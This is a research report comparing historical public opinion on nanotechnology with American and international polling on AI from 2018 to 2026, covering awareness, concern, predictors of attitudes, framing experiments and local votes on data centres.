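People who work on AI policy often look to nanotechnology for lessons, but they seldom look at surveys of public opinion about it. Andrew Maynard, who had worked on nanotechnology's risks for the US government, and Dudley (2023) called nanotechnology "the artificial intelligence of its time" in The Conversation. Both technologies raised hopes of a new industrial revolution and fears of job losses and total destruction. They argue that nanotechnology did well because the field brought in outsiders early, including activists and social scientists, and that AI policymakers are wrong to consult mostly company heads and technical experts.

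It is hard to tell how much this engagement achieved. Nerlich (2018), in *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*, observed that the expected outcry over nanotechnology never came, and left open whether this was despite the public engagement or because of it. She also noted that most people never became very aware of the technology. If so, few can have noticed the engagement, and low awareness alone might explain the lack of outcry.

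*Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a review of research on governing AI, lists nanotechnology among its examples of failed governance. Australia, the United States and Britain got poor results when they asked companies to volunteer data on nanomaterials, and attempts to write guidelines for nanoparticles between 2004 and 2007 also failed. Maas draws lessons about public reactions from other cases, such as GM crops and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

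*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest review of public opinion on AI. It cites research on trust and nuclear power but not Satterfield et al. No published work on AI seems to use the 2009 meta-analysis as a reference point, so the comparison of its figures with AI polls is original to this report.

### Familiarity, benefits and the unsure share

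Familiarity is the easiest of the three measures to compare, because pollsters asked about both technologies in much the same way. About half of the people in the pooled nanotechnology surveys had heard nothing about nanotechnology. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) and found that a median of 14 percent had heard nothing at all about AI, while 34 percent had heard a lot. But people who say they have heard of AI may have different things in mind, such as a chatbot or a film robot.

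AI today is also much further along than nanotechnology was in 2009. A fairer comparison is the June 2018 survey of Americans in Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), conducted more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. The table compares it with later American polls. The 2026 figures come from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), which compares five recent surveys that used random samples. Except in the first row, the last column is 100 minus the sum of the other answers.

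| Survey and sample | Question | Positive | Middle | Negative | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 (2,000) | Support or oppose developing AI | 41% | 28% | 22% | 10% |
| Pew, November 2021 (10,260) | More excited or more concerned | 18% | 45% | 37% | 0% |
| Pew, December 2022 (11,004) | Same | 15% | 46% | 38% | 1% |
| Pew, August 2023 (11,201) | Same | 10% | 36% | 52% | 2% |
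| Quinnipiac, March 2026 (1,397) | More good or more harm | 34% | – | 55% | 11% |
| Pew, June 2026 (3,488) | Same as earlier Pew surveys | 9% | 37% | 52% | 2% |

In 2018, supporters of AI outnumbered opponents by almost 2 to 1, a smaller lead than the 3 to 1 in the pooled nanotechnology surveys. By 2026 the balance had reversed, with all five of Roser's surveys finding more negative than positive views.

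The size of the negative lead depends heavily on the question. It is more than 5 to 1 in Pew's latest survey and about 1.6 to 1 in Quinnipiac University's. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited or more concerned, and someone could be concerned but still expect AI to do more good than harm. Quinnipiac's question is closer to the ones about nanotechnology, so 1.6 to 1 is the better figure to compare with the earlier 3 to 1.

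Americans are also unusually worried about AI. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 34 percent of people were more concerned than excited, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were more excited. The share who were more concerned was 50 percent in the United States and 16 percent in South Korea. Dreksler and colleagues report that people in China and India are often more positive than people in Western countries. The nanotechnology surveys pooled answers from North America, Europe and Japan, so comparing them with an American poll alone exaggerates the difference between opinion of nanotechnology and opinion of AI.

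The share of people who were unsure averaged 44 percent for nanotechnology but is between 0 and 11 percent in the AI surveys. The 37 percent who chose Pew's middle answer in 2026 should not be counted as unsure, because being equally concerned and excited is an opinion, though some people may pick that answer to avoid saying they have none.

But part of the difference comes from the method. Zhang and Dafoe gave respondents a short explanation of AI before asking their view, and 10 percent said they did not know. When Kahan's team gave Americans a short definition of nanotechnology, 11 percent offered no opinion. People seem about equally willing to judge the two technologies after a short explanation, so a low share of unsure answers is weak evidence that they had a view of AI before the interview.

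### Polls since September 2026

Public attention to AI risk rose sharply in September 2026, and several pollsters ran surveys in the following weeks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People who expected AI to do harm in their daily lives still outnumbered those who expected it to do good. Respondents worried more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI threatening humans.

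In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten wanted it kept under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). In an Ipsos survey of 2,545 Americans that month, 17 percent called AI's effect on society "extremely bad" and 2 percent called it "extremely good", according to Roser.

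CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they are hopeful about scientific advances but worried about jobs. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports similar views from a poll conducted on 18–21 September.

It is less clear whether the attention changed anyone's mind. Pollsters hadn't asked most of these questions in the same form earlier in the year, and Pew's last survey was in June. Majorities of Americans were already negative about AI in the spring, though YouGov's headline suggests a quick rise in concern.

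### Concern rose along with awareness

As with nanotechnology, people who had heard the most about AI were less negative about it than others. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, 31 percent of Americans who had heard a lot about AI were more concerned than excited and 23 percent were more excited than concerned, a smaller gap than among the public as a whole.

Americans' awareness of AI and their concern about it both rose between December 2022 and August 2023, so a forecast that support would grow with awareness would have failed within a year. According to Pew's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), the share who had heard a lot about AI rose by 7 points, to 33 percent, while the share who were more concerned than excited rose by 14 points. Concern also grew among people who had heard a lot. In that group, 47 percent were more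 concerned than excited by August, and only 15 percent were more excited than concerned.

At both dates the well-informed were less worried than everyone else, but the country as a whole became more worried as it became better informed. People who like technology may have learned about AI first, with warier people learning later, or news about AI may have become more negative. Either could also explain why worry rose among the well-informed, because that group had gained new members. Kahan's team had warned against forecasting that worry about nanotechnology would fall as people learned more about it.

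Direct experience has not reversed the trend either. Quinnipiac reported in the title of its March 2026 results that Americans' use of AI was increasing "while views on it sour". This counts against any simple rule that familiarity brings approval. It does not show that using AI makes people dislike it, because some users may like it more than they did while non-users turn against it.

The Pew series is also the closest thing to a test, outside an interview, of how easily opinion changes. American opinion shifted a lot in eight months and then settled. The concerned share was 52 percent in August 2023 and again in June 2026, despite three years of heavy news coverage and much more capable systems. Opinion may have been easy to change while AI was new to most people and become firmer once they had formed a view. But a stable total can hide people moving in opposite directions, and Pew's middle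 group is large enough for another shift.

### Experiments on AI opinion

Experiments show more directly how information can affect opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described the harm it does now, or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned participants much more than catastrophic risks throughout.

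A few headlines can change people's opinion of a particular AI risk, as one-sided descriptions changed opinion of nanotechnology in Cobb's experiment. The order of people's concerns seems harder to change, since reading about catastrophe did not lead participants to put it first.

Changing people's beliefs about a risk may also leave their policy preferences unchanged. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), Baobao Zhang told American workers about automation's current and future effects on jobs. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their preferences on welfare, immigration or trade. If this held generally, the malleability of risk judgements would matter less to policymakers. Welfare and immigration are old political disputes, though, and people may have much less settled views on new questions such as how to license AI systems.

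Like the nanotechnology experiments, these studies measured opinion soon after people had read something, so they cannot show whether the effect lasts.

### What predicts attitudes to AI

Several factors that predict people's views of nanotechnology also predict their views of AI. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults, and 425 technology workers on an online master's course, about six uses of AI. Individualism, egalitarianism, a general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology helped explain people's attitudes. The first two are close to the values that Kahan's team measured. People who saw more benefit in AI were more favourable to its use, but this did not carry over to their views on how to govern it.

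For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 Germans to rate the risk, benefit and value of 71 scenarios for what AI might do in future, from medical care to warfare. Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for about 96 percent of the differences between the scenarios' average value ratings, and benefit counted for more than risk. The figure is so high partly because averaging smooths out disagreement between people. People's affect towards each scenario may also have produced all three ratings.

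Little evidence confirms that possibility. Dreksler and colleagues used a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI, the vast majority of which asked what people believe rather than how they feel. They also found low to middling trust in technology companies and governments to manage AI. Low trust is consistent with high concern, but national averages do not show that the people who distrust these institutions are the same people who worry about AI.

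In *Who Is Skeptical About Scientific Innovation?*, Većkalov and colleagues (2023) surveyed 614 Dutch people about AI, nanotechnology and human gene editing. More spiritual people were more sceptical of all three, while religiosity consistently predicted scepticism of gene editing only. If the same outlook affects people's views of both AI and nanotechnology, some findings about nanotechnology should also apply to AI. However, the samples were small and only Dutch, and American researchers had found that religion was linked to views of nanotechnology.

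Kahan forecast that Americans might split over nanotechnology, so political division is the predictor to watch for AI. In Pew's June survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. YouGov found a much wider gap in September, when 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The surveys asked different questions, so the wider gap does not necessarily mean that the parties moved apart over the summer. In June, only about one in ten people in either party were more excited than concerned, so the parties were not yet divided in the way Kahan had in mind.

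### How far the analogy holds

More than a billion people use AI, so many survey respondents can draw on their own experience, such as asking a chatbot for medical advice or losing work to one. Most people who wore socks made with nanotechnology did not know it, and had to form an opinion from a definition and a general feeling about science. That difference alone makes the surveys pooled in the meta-analysis a poor guide to what people think of AI in general today.

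Nanotechnology also got little news coverage compared with AI, and scientists in the field dismissed grey goo as fiction. By contrast, in May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Such a warning may carry unusual weight because it comes from people with a financial interest in reassuring the public, though sceptics can answer that it also advertises how powerful their products are.

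AI also depends on data centres, which people can vote on. In November 2026, Americans decided 41 local ballot measures on them in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), and opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

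Those are objections to living near a data centre rather than to AI itself, and a person could vote against a data centre and still use a chatbot every day. Measures like these also tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. Even so, residents bear burdens they did not choose while most of the benefits go elsewhere. People never had such a local reason to organise against nanotechnology.

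Defenders of the analogy can reply that it applies only to AI risks people have thought little about. People may have opinions about chatbots but have barely considered whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, or what would happen if companies built systems more capable than any human. Nobody has experience of such systems, so survey respondents have to form an opinion on the spot, much as people did with nanotechnology in 2005.

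Zhang and Dafoe's survey gives this reply some support. The Americans surveyed favoured developing AI by 41 percent to 22 percent, but they were more pessimistic about AI that could do nearly all human work. Only 26 percent expected it to be good for humanity, 34 percent expected it to be bad, and about 40 percent took neither side. Views of existing AI did not simply carry over to the AI that might follow it. The headline experiments also support the reply, since a small amount of reading changed how concerned people were about catastrophe.

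In Quinnipiac's September poll, 38 percent of respondents were "very concerned" and 35 percent "somewhat" concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes the combined 73 percent to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival, but that figure may include people without a settled view. Someone who had never thought about the matter could easily say they were somewhat concerned, because it sounds more prudent than saying they are not concerned. Those who were "very concerned" are more likely to have a settled view, though a single interview cannot confirm it.

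Pollsters could test whether opinion of extreme AI risks resembles the opinion of nanotechnology that Satterfield et al. described. They could offer "I haven't thought about it" as an answer, vary the order of arguments, and question the same people again some months later. The two would be alike if many people said they hadn't thought about it, or changed their answers when little had happened in between. If most people gave the same answer twice, the resemblance would be hard to defend.
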